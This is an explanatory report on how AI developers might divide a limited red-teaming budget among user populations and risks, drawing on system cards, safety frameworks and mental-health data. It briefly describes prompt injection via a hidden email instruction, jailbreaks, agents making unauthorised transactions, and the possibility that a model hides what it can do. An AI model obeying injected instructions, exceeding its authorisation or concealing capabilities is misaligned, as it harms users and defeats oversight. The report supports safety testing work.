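# How to divide a limited red-teaming budget among user populations and risks

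## What is a red-teaming budget, and why must it be divided?

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. AI developers took the term from computer security. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), the practice started with security flaws and now also covers harmful, biased and misleading behaviour.

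A red-teaming budget is the amount of red-teaming that a developer can pay for and complete in a given period. A convenient unit is the tester-day, which is one day of skilled testing plus the review and repair it leads to. The budget must cover many populations, meaning groups of people whom the system could harm, whether or not they use it. Each population faces several kinds of harm, and each combination of a population and a kind of harm is a population–risk pair. A tester who spends a day testing for bad medical advice in English can't use that day to test for bad medical advice in Amharic, or for fraud.

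### Who tests, and how

Testers may work for the developer or come from outside. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes among outside testers specialists in fields such as law and medicine, academic groups, firms that sell red teaming as a service, and members of the public who compete for prizes. A tester who works by hand writes a prompt, reads the reply, adjusts the prompt and tries again. In automated red teaming, software runs this loop. Usually, an attacker model writes the prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). OpenAI also combines the two methods by having people write a first set of attacks and a model generate more from them.

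*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. These counts show what researchers write about better than how companies spend their hours. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and the time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Even when testing is automated, a person still has to choose what to look for, and that choice matters a good deal. The researchers also ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacker fixed and changing only the written instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. They conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Problems that affect a particular population will mostly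 stay hidden unless someone directs an exercise at that population.

That decision includes whom the tester pretends to be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the choice to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a con artist who talks an employee into opening the door, it gives the team personnel files, because lockpicks would only give them away. In AI testing, a threat model is a description of who might cause harm, how, and in what setting.

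A threat model can include people who mean no harm. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's red team plays both scammers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot as a user who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental-health advice and one who spoke of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge it "probably worse" for an innocent user to receive harmful content than for someone who tricks the model to receive the same content, and they complain that most AI safety research still assumes an adversary.

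### From a finding to a repair

A red-teaming finding protects users only after someone acts on it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers at OpenAI record the prompt, the reply, the category of harm and a risk level. Staff then determine whether an existing policy covers the case. If none does, they have to write one or change their view of how the model should behave before engineers can retrain the model or add a filter.

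OpenAI's work on the image generator DALL-E 3 shows how open-ended testing can lead to a test that can be repeated cheaply. Testers found weaknesses that included self-harm imagery and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) for sexual content. OpenAI then had its language model GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote each bad request before generating an image.

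Repeating red teaming matters because repairs can fail, or stop working when the model changes. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against each new model, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a round-the-clock team for new jailbreaks. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" when an organisation does not track its findings, rank them, repair them and check the repairs. A tester-day therefore has to include review and repair, because a budget that counted only the hours of attack would overstate what it buys.

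### What is scarce, and what has become cheap

Automation has made attack attempts cheap. OpenAI trained an attacker model against defending models that improved alongside it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a comparison on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. The automated attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. Repairs are partly automated too, since OpenAI uses these attacks to train its next models. GPT-5.6 Sol, trained this way, failed on 0.05 per cent of the attacker's direct injections.

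That last figure should be read with caution because it comes from an attacker that had helped to train the defence. The security company Gray Swan tested the same model on a different set of 1,810 injections from its competitions, and the model failed within fifteen attempts at an estimated rate of 27 per cent. OpenAI reports 8.5 per cent for the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra. Prompt injection is also unusually well suited to automated testing, because a program can check whether the agent sent the file to the attacker. It is much harder for a program to score whether a reply made a desperate person feel worse.

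Expert judgement is therefore still scarce. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a judge model can handle simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources found that more than half of the tools used AI judges. It found no discussion of how reliable those judges were, and no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that manual testing does not scale and that automated testing often misses context. Suitable people may become scarcer relative to the need, since, as Ahmad and colleagues note, judging a more capable model takes a more knowledgeable person. The OpenAI and Microsoft teams also warn that reading harmful material can cause psychological harm.

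Outside testers also get little time with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. The blogger miclchen gathered the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help and some spot checks. They range from three weeks for the evaluation group METR on GPT-5 to three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A later review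 can still uncover problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, but it comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. The deadline is partly the developer's choice. OpenAI, for example, held back parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find faults in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour working days, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. Because so many attempts can produce so few findings, the number of prompts is a poor measure of what testing achieved, and it is better to budget days of skilled work.

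### What differs between populations

Four quantities affect how many of those days a population might need. Size is the number of people in it. Exposure is how often they encounter a situation where the harm can occur. For example, adults in general ask a chatbot about recipes and train tickets far more often than about suicide. Severity is how bad the harm is for someone who suffers it. Attacker interest is how much someone could gain by causing the harm on purpose, and therefore how hard they will try. Criminals will work for weeks to get into company email, but they gain nothing from making a chatbot give a wrong cooking time.

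Expected harm combines these factors by multiplying the number of people by the probability of harm to each and by its severity. The probability depends on exposure and on how often the system fails once the situation arises. Testing and repair lower only the failure rate. Attacker interest also affects the probability, but it differs from the other factors because attackers can react to a repair. All four factors are hard to estimate, especially exposure and severity.

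Counting users is a poor way to measure the size of an affected population, because the person harmed is often someone else. In CSET's example of an image editor, a malicious user makes an intimate picture of someone without consent, and the victim is the person pictured, who may never have heard of the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a language model to speech software to show that it could talk people into a scam. The user is the scammer, and the victim is the person being spoken to. In their email example, the user is the victim. A scammer with no access to the assistant sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant reads it while summarising the inbox and gives the user a malicious link. A developer who looked only at its own customers' complaints would miss the victims in the first two examples.

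### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 400 tester-days for the coming year to divide among four population–risk pairs. All the figures are invented and the harm unit is arbitrary, so only the comparison between pairs matters.

| Population–risk pair | People | Yearly harm before testing (units) | Harm per million people (units) | Yearly harm after 100 days on each pair (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
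| General adult users who get wrong everyday advice | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 | 3,679 |
| Speakers of a rarely tested language who get the same advice | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 |
| Users in mental-health crisis who get harmful replies | 200,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 736 |
| Third parties who suffer from deliberate misuse | 100 million | 4,000 | 40 | 1,472 |
| Total | | 17,000 | | about 6,250 |

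These totals can come from very different circumstances. The 10,000 units for general adults could come from a yearly chance of harm of one in a thousand and a severity of 0.1 units. The 2,000 units for the 200,000 users in crisis could come from the same chance of harm and a severity of 10 units.

Testing reduces the harm in each pair according to one formula:

residual harm = starting harm × exp(−days/100)

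Here "exp" is the exponential function, and residual harm is the expected harm that remains after testing and repair. A hundred days of testing reduce the harm to about 37 per cent of its starting value, and every further 69 days or so halve what is left. For general adults, the first day prevents about 100 units of harm and the hundredth day prevents about 37.

The simplest division gives each pair 100 days. Every row then falls to 37 per cent of its starting harm, and the total falls from 17,000 units to about 6,250. Putting all 400 days into the largest problem, wrong advice to general adults, would cut that row to 183 units but leave the other three at a combined 7,000, for a total of 7,183. Equal division therefore leaves less total harm, but it does not even out the risks that people face. Users in crisis began with a hundred times as much harm per million people as general adults,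 and the ratio is the same afterwards, at 3,679 units against 37.

The formula makes three assumptions. The first is that returns diminish, which is plausible if testers find the easy faults first. The second is that the same figure of 100 days applies to every pair. This is a simplification, since a pair that needs clinicians may well yield results more slowly than one that a script can probe. The third is that the harm never reaches zero, which fits the view of Bullwinkel and colleagues that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

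It also assumes that the developer fixes what the testers find, and that the fixes keep working. In practice, a fix can wait on a policy decision, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may introduce new risks. The assumption is even stronger for the misuse row, because attackers would have to keep behaving as before while the developer fixes one vulnerability after another.

Finally, the formula assumes that a day spent on one pair does nothing for any other. Microsoft has evidence that this is too strict. Its Phi-3.5 models had safety training only in English, but when the red team tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well". Those languages are widely used, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether the same holds for languages with little training data. That question matters for the second row of the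 table, which is about speakers of a language that testers rarely reach.

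## How do developers decide what to test today?

Developers mostly divide their red teaming by judgement. Staff choose what to test by looking at what a new model can do, what went wrong with earlier models and how people are likely to use the system. OpenAI and Microsoft have both published accounts of how they do this, and neither contains an expected-harm calculation like the one in the worked example.

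### How OpenAI and Microsoft choose

OpenAI starts with threat modelling. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this can take into account early results that suggest where a model has become more capable, areas where earlier models caused policy problems, the relevant context, and the expected uses of the system. Ideally, each area of testing then comes with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Answering it requires a developer to specify a population–risk pair (what harm, to whom) and a threat model (posed by whom or what).

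The areas that Ahmad and colleagues give as examples, however, are nearly all subjects, such as natural sciences, cybersecurity, medicine, law, privacy and elections. Populations appear mainly under bias and fairness, where the sample questions concern race, ethnicity and religion in decisions such as hiring and lending. The choice of subjects changes with the product. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people for DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), outside testing of its o1 models covered jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, natural sciences and AI research.

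Internal teams generally decide first what to test, because they see the early results and know how the model was made. Outside experts can then narrow or widen that choice. This order is sensible when time is short, but it favours problems the company already knows about, which are those somebody has tested for or complained about. If no tester has ever tried the model in Amharic, there is no record of failures in Amharic, and the internal team has little reason to hire an Amharic speaker. Outside experts could point this out, but OpenAI recruits them to suit the priorities it has already set.

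Microsoft's red team starts with what could go wrong in the real world and works backwards to how it could happen, an approach that Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it. Knowing what the system can do rules out some tests. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, a scheme that encodes text as letters and digits, so testing it with base64 attacks "would likely be a waste of resources". The setting matters because the same model can do far more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story.

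Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to try simple attacks before elaborate ones, because real attackers mostly use simple ones. They cite a study of 100 web pages that got past an automated phishing detector, in which attackers relied on tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. All of this advice saves tester-days, and a team can follow it without estimating expected harm, but it doesn't help much when the team must choose between two serious harms to different people.

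Microsoft has gone somewhat further for users in distress. Its red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe test scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort possible harms by severity. The guidelines would supply one of the missing quantities, severity, for this one population.

Microsoft has also begun to pay for knowledge that its own staff lack. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which combines gifts to 18 university labs on six continents with a network of specialists who can join tests that need a particular language, culture or technical field. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many of the most dangerous failures require expertise that no single internal team can fully reproduce.

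Microsoft chooses which labs receive the gifts, but the gifts carry no conditions, so the labs decide what to study. The alliance may therefore find problems that nobody at Microsoft had thought of, but the gifts don't guarantee that anyone will test for a given population. One recipient is a group that studies longer-term concerns about highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). Another runs a Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026).

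### What OpenAI's system cards cover

A system card describes a model and the safety tests its developer ran. The table below lists tests from the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026. The first column is an interpretation, because OpenAI sorts most of its tests by subject.

| Who could be harmed | What OpenAI tests | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 | Six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance | Better in all six |
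| Users in mental distress | Long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Better in all three |
| Patients and clinicians | Answers about health, on the benchmarks HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | 58.3 against 57.0, and 64.7 against 60.5 |
| Users who need correct facts | Conversations in which earlier users had flagged a factual error | Substantially fewer errors |
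| Users who let an agent act for them | Office and browser tasks with room for costly mistakes | Unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of tests against 38.0 per cent, without the usual confirmation rules |
| Third parties | Jailbreaks that seek help with biological, violent or cyber attacks | Higher refusal rates |

Two of the four pairs in the worked example, users in crisis and third parties harmed by misuse, have close counterparts here. General adults have a partial counterpart in the tests of health answers and factual errors. The OpenAI contents list shows no counterpart for speakers of a rarely tested language. No heading in the card's first nine chapters mentions speakers of a particular language, older people or people with disabilities. Headings are a rough guide, since a general test may well include prompts in many languages, but they don't show how well the model protects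 any of these groups.

Later system cards still cover teenagers and people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) both include sections on users under 18 and on simulated conversations about mental health, as well as a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

OpenAI's choice of test cases also affects who benefits. It built its main safety tests and its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Many of the prompts come from conversations with real users, and the factual accuracy test uses conversations that users flagged. This directs effort towards known weaknesses, where fixes are likely to do some good. It also favours people who use the product a lot and report its mistakes over third parties, who have no conversation to flag.

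In the chapters on model safety, robustness and health, OpenAI gives scores for these tests but doesn't say how it divided staff time among them. The length of each section is a poor guide, because a new and complicated test needs more explanation than a familiar one, however much work it took to run. The card has about two pages on users under 18 and about 23 on alignment (whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits), but that difference may not match the difference in staff time.

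Capability ratings show more clearly how OpenAI sets priorities. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, ties safeguards to what a model can do. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, the company encrypted copies of the model, extended its monitoring, required new alignment tests before staff could use the model, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities before safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is now rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas.

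Once a model crosses the threshold for a rating of this kind, the developer has to do the work, without needing to show that spending the same days elsewhere would prevent less harm. Nothing in these three categories triggers tests for teenagers and people in distress in the same way, so the share of the budget for those tests depends more on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

### Figures on time and money

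Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, and that a growing share of the operations looked for harmful content as well as security flaws. The number of operations is a poor measure of effort, though, because one operation may take far longer than another.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside test. The biosecurity group received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had about 15 working days from access to final report, fewer than the European code's 20, and only one week with the versions closest to launch.

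SecureBio tested an early version of an OpenAI model with its external filters switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened the model's own refusals as a second layer of defence.

NYU and Pistorius each report a gift of $25,000 through Microsoft's alliance. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. Because the money supports general research, it can't be converted directly into tester-days. To judge how a company divided its budget, an outsider would need to know how much went to each population, and none of these figures includes that.

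### The people who write the tests

Many tests reuse public collections of prompts, so the people who write those prompts have some influence over who gets protected. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had created red-teaming datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. The researchers found 107 suitable people or teams by searching public repositories for such datasets, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, citations and other signs of use.

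The study's participants often did not address the question "risk for whom". They tended to think about a generic population, without considering young people or older adults separately. Without a target population, they had no particular group whose needs the prompts should reflect and no obvious person to ask whether a reply was harmful.

How participants saw the task partly explains this. Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, where success means finding many different prompts that elicit harmful replies, regardless of whom the replies would harm. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, although a conversation with someone in crisis can go wrong gradually. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

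Participants still decided which harms mattered. One filled a dataset mostly with requests for illegal advice because "this is most important and most straightforward", and included less fake news about celebrities. Another, who was testing for stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm too, so one researcher's quick judgement can determine what several later teams test.

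The study is limited evidence about developers because fifteen of its participants were doctoral students, and only three of the sixteen people invited from industry took part. The interviews show how influential public datasets come about, but they can't show how OpenAI or Google divides its staff. This limit matters because the study's findings differ substantially from the Astra card, which describes separate OpenAI tests for teenagers and for long conversations about mental health.

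### How safety frameworks rank risks

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. These would be a natural place to explain why one risk gets more attention than another. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

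The frameworks did slightly worse on identifying risks, with a median of 16 per cent. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, usually cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies don't explain why they chose these and left others out. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risks, so outsiders can't work out the expected harm or check the ranking.

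OpenAI and Meta come closest to stating a rule. According to Stelling and colleagues, a risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The companies don't explain how the risks they exclude fail this test, but some of the pairs in the worked example would fail it. Bad everyday advice existed long before chatbots, so it isn't new. Emotional dependence builds up slowly and may be hard to measure. The rule is reasonable for a policy on catastrophes, but using it to divide a whole red-teaming budget would be a mistake, because it would exclude most of the harm in the table before anyone had counted it.

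The frameworks also focus too much on risks the companies already know about. Stelling and colleagues scored every company at 10 per cent or less on its commitment to look for entirely new kinds of risk, and found no firm commitment to use red-teaming results to update the company's picture of how harm could occur. If a tester discovers an unexpected danger to some population, nobody is responsible under the framework for moving tester-days towards it.

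These grades measure only what companies have published. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good private methods would score badly if its public document was short. Good promises would also earn a high score even if the company didn't keep them. The researchers graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The paper discloses that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write one of the frameworks, which belongs to the technology company G42. The finding on probability and severity depends less on the graders' judgement than the percentages do, because it only requires checking whether a company published a score.

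### What the law requires

These frameworks are becoming compulsory under two sets of rules that Stelling and colleagues describe. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

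Both rules probably lead developers to put more effort into the risks that their frameworks cover. A manager with 20 tester-days left has a legal reason to finish a cyberattack test that the company has promised, but neither law gives the manager a legal reason to start a new test in Amharic. The Californian fine may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because it punishes them for breaking their own commitments and vague commitments are legally safer. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording, such as promises that a company "may consider" a step.

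Legal duties can also broaden testing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one researcher who designed tests around the AI Act's requirements, including those on bias, and fixed 22 categories of risk in advance. The researcher also ran sessions in Spanish and Basque. Fixed categories make it easy to show that testing has covered what the law requires, but testers may overlook a harm that fits none of them.

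### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Some researchers argue that catastrophic risks need attention first, before there is evidence of harm, because society may not get a chance to learn from its mistakes. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an AI-assisted biological weapon, or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could do irreversible damage the first time. They add that dangerous abilities may appear before safeguards are ready, that a model might hide what it can do, and that competition pushes companies to hurry.

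Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming still assumes that danger comes from a hostile person, and so neglects harms that nobody intends. They cite an experiment in which language models gave speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. No attacker was involved, and a tester who only tried to make the models explain bomb-making would have missed this bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues share part of this concern and also criticize research that assumes an adversary.

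The evidence that developers neglect some user populations is stronger than the evidence that focusing on catastrophic risks causes this neglect. Most participants in the interview study weren't working on catastrophic risks, but they still overlooked particular populations. They were looking for prompts that would get past a safeguard, often with requests for ordinary illegal advice. OpenAI tests for both biological misuse and teenage self-harm, and Microsoft's red team increased its work on harmful content while its overall workload grew. Still, the two kinds of testing compete to some extent. They need different experts, such as virologists and psychiatrists, but the same budget may have to pay for both, and a few weeks before release developers may have time to act on only one set of findings.

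How much each side should get depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a fifth pair, a catastrophe that would cause 100 million units of harm. If its yearly probability is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is 10,000 units, as much as from all the bad everyday advice to general adults. If the probability is one in a million, the expected harm is 100 units, a tenth of the smallest row in the table. Two careful people who agree about what matters could hold these two estimates and reach opposite conclusions about the budget.

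The argument from irreversibility depends less on that number, and it gives a reason to run some tests before release and leave others until later. If a model gives bad cooking times, its developer can learn of the fault from complaints and fix it within days. But a later fix can't undo an epidemic, or the death of someone whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, so the argument gives equal reason to test for risks to users in crisis before release.

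## How can exposure and severity be measured, and who is protected least?

To compare users in crisis with the other groups in the worked example, a developer has to know how many users are in crisis, how often the system fails them and how much harm each failure does. OpenAI has published initial estimates of the number of users in crisis, but warns that these may change materially.

### How many users are in crisis?

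According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. That would mean about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

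The worked example needs a yearly count, which can't be calculated from a weekly count alone. The yearly count would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people came back every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The two cases call for different tests, since someone who returns every night for months may run into failures that would never appear in a single conversation.

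The weekly figure is uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are a real concern) and recall (the share of concerning conversations that the detector finds). If 1,500 of a million users (0.15 per cent) show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Its precision is 12 per cent, and a developer who counted every flag as a real case would overestimate the number of users showing these signs more than sevenfold.

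A stricter detector might catch only half of the 1,500 and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,750 people, which is close to the true number, but more than half of them would be false alarms, and it would miss 750 people in danger. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that a detector is accurate. OpenAI's post gives neither the precision nor the recall of its detector, so outsiders can't correct the estimate.

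Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, reports that the industry also has no agreed way to identify suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so two companies could publish different rates for identical users. Raicu cites a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. This is a reason to be more cautious about OpenAI's claims of improvement than about the prevalence figures, which are less obviously flattering.

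A year later, these are still the figures to use. *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), a commentary that Information for Practice reproduced in April, relied on them and warned that the shift from text to voice would probably make matters worse. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rates have stayed the same, but if they have, each week at least 700,000 of those users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

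*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a story of persecution. These figures don't show whether Claude or OpenAI's chatbot has more users in trouble, because they are shares of conversations while OpenAI's are shares of users, and vulnerability is a wider category than crisis. They do support OpenAI's general finding that such conversations are a small share of the total but still numerous.

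### Why hard tests don't give everyday failure rates

To estimate harm, a developer needs to know both how many people are in crisis and how often its model fails them. Published test scores don't measure that failure rate. OpenAI's automated graders found that its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to get them wrong, so ChatGPT could fail far fewer than 9 per cent of the 1.2 million users (108,000 people) each week.

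The same model can score very differently on different test cases. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 77 per cent on those conversations. In an addendum to the model's system card, OpenAI reports that the same version scored 87 per cent on another hard set, which covers users who express an intention to harm themselves.

Results that Anthropic published in December 2025 varied more between tests. When users sent a single message that clearly indicated risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7 per cent. Over several exchanges, the scores fell to 86 and 78 per cent. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, and Opus 4.5 scored 91 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent. Sonnet's failure rate therefore ranged from 1.3 to 27 per cent, depending on the test. Longer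 conversations are probably more realistic for a person in crisis, but Anthropic designed the last test to see whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes, and most users don't start with a conversation that has already gone wrong.

Hard tests don't reliably show the size of an improvement either. OpenAI's update cut failures on its difficult mental health conversations from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent, but the company estimated a reduction of 65 per cent in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was 61 per cent on the hard test and 65 per cent in real traffic. A developer who expected the same reduction in real traffic as on the test would have been about right for suicide and self-harm but too optimistic for psychosis and mania. OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates in real traffic before and after the update, so its figures don't provide the failure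 rate needed to calculate expected harm.

The obvious remedy is to grade a random sample of real conversations, but when a risk is rare, the sample has to be very large. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of messages, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 of them. If the model answered 5 per cent of those 100 badly, the reviewers would find about five failures. A detector can narrow the search, but then the sample leaves out whatever the detector misses. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even a perfect sample would leave some doubt about what counts as a failure.

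### Combining failure rates with exposure

Most published safety tests don't attempt to estimate real-world harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result is a pass rate that counts every failure equally. The researchers propose a simple correction that takes exposure into account:

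calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a given harm category. Together, they estimate how often, per query, a user asks for something harmful and gets it. Yu and colleagues illustrate this method with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, so the numbers don't describe current models.

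Two of the four printed results don't follow from the formula. The table below gives everything except the refusal rates per million queries.

| Category | Refusal rate | Queries in the category | Harmful replies, as printed | Harmful replies, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
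| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content would be correct if the two prevalences were swapped, so a swap somewhere in the table probably caused the error. The table doesn't show whether the prevalences or the results are wrong, and the ranking depends on which it is. Sexual content produces about six times as many harmful replies as violence if the printed prevalences are right, but violence produces nearly ten times as many as sexual content if they were swapped.

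The basic point holds despite the error. The model refused at least 80 per cent of requests in every category, so the four categories would look fairly similar in a table of pass rates, but they differ by a factor of hundreds when prevalence is included.

The formula itself also has weaknesses. It applies a refusal rate from test prompts to real queries, which may be easier or harder. It treats a refusal as a success, which makes sense for a request to plan an attack but not for a desperate person who needs to hear about a helpline. It also leaves out severity. By the recomputed figures, the model gives about 820 harmful replies on sexual content for every one on self-harm, so giving self-harm an equal share of attention would require judging that one bad reply there does about 820 times as much damage.

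### How bad is a failure?

Few benchmarks help with that decision. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds, such as earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

Ranking harms by severity is not enough to divide a budget, which also depends on how much worse each level is than the one below. Yu and colleagues built a test on teenagers' mental health using a clinical scale that rates a young person's need for help from 0 to 3. With the help of experts, they converted the four levels to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so ten cases at level 1 count as much as one at level 3. If the weights were evenly spaced, three cases at level 1 would count as much. Even spacing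 would keep the levels in the same order but move effort towards common, milder problems.

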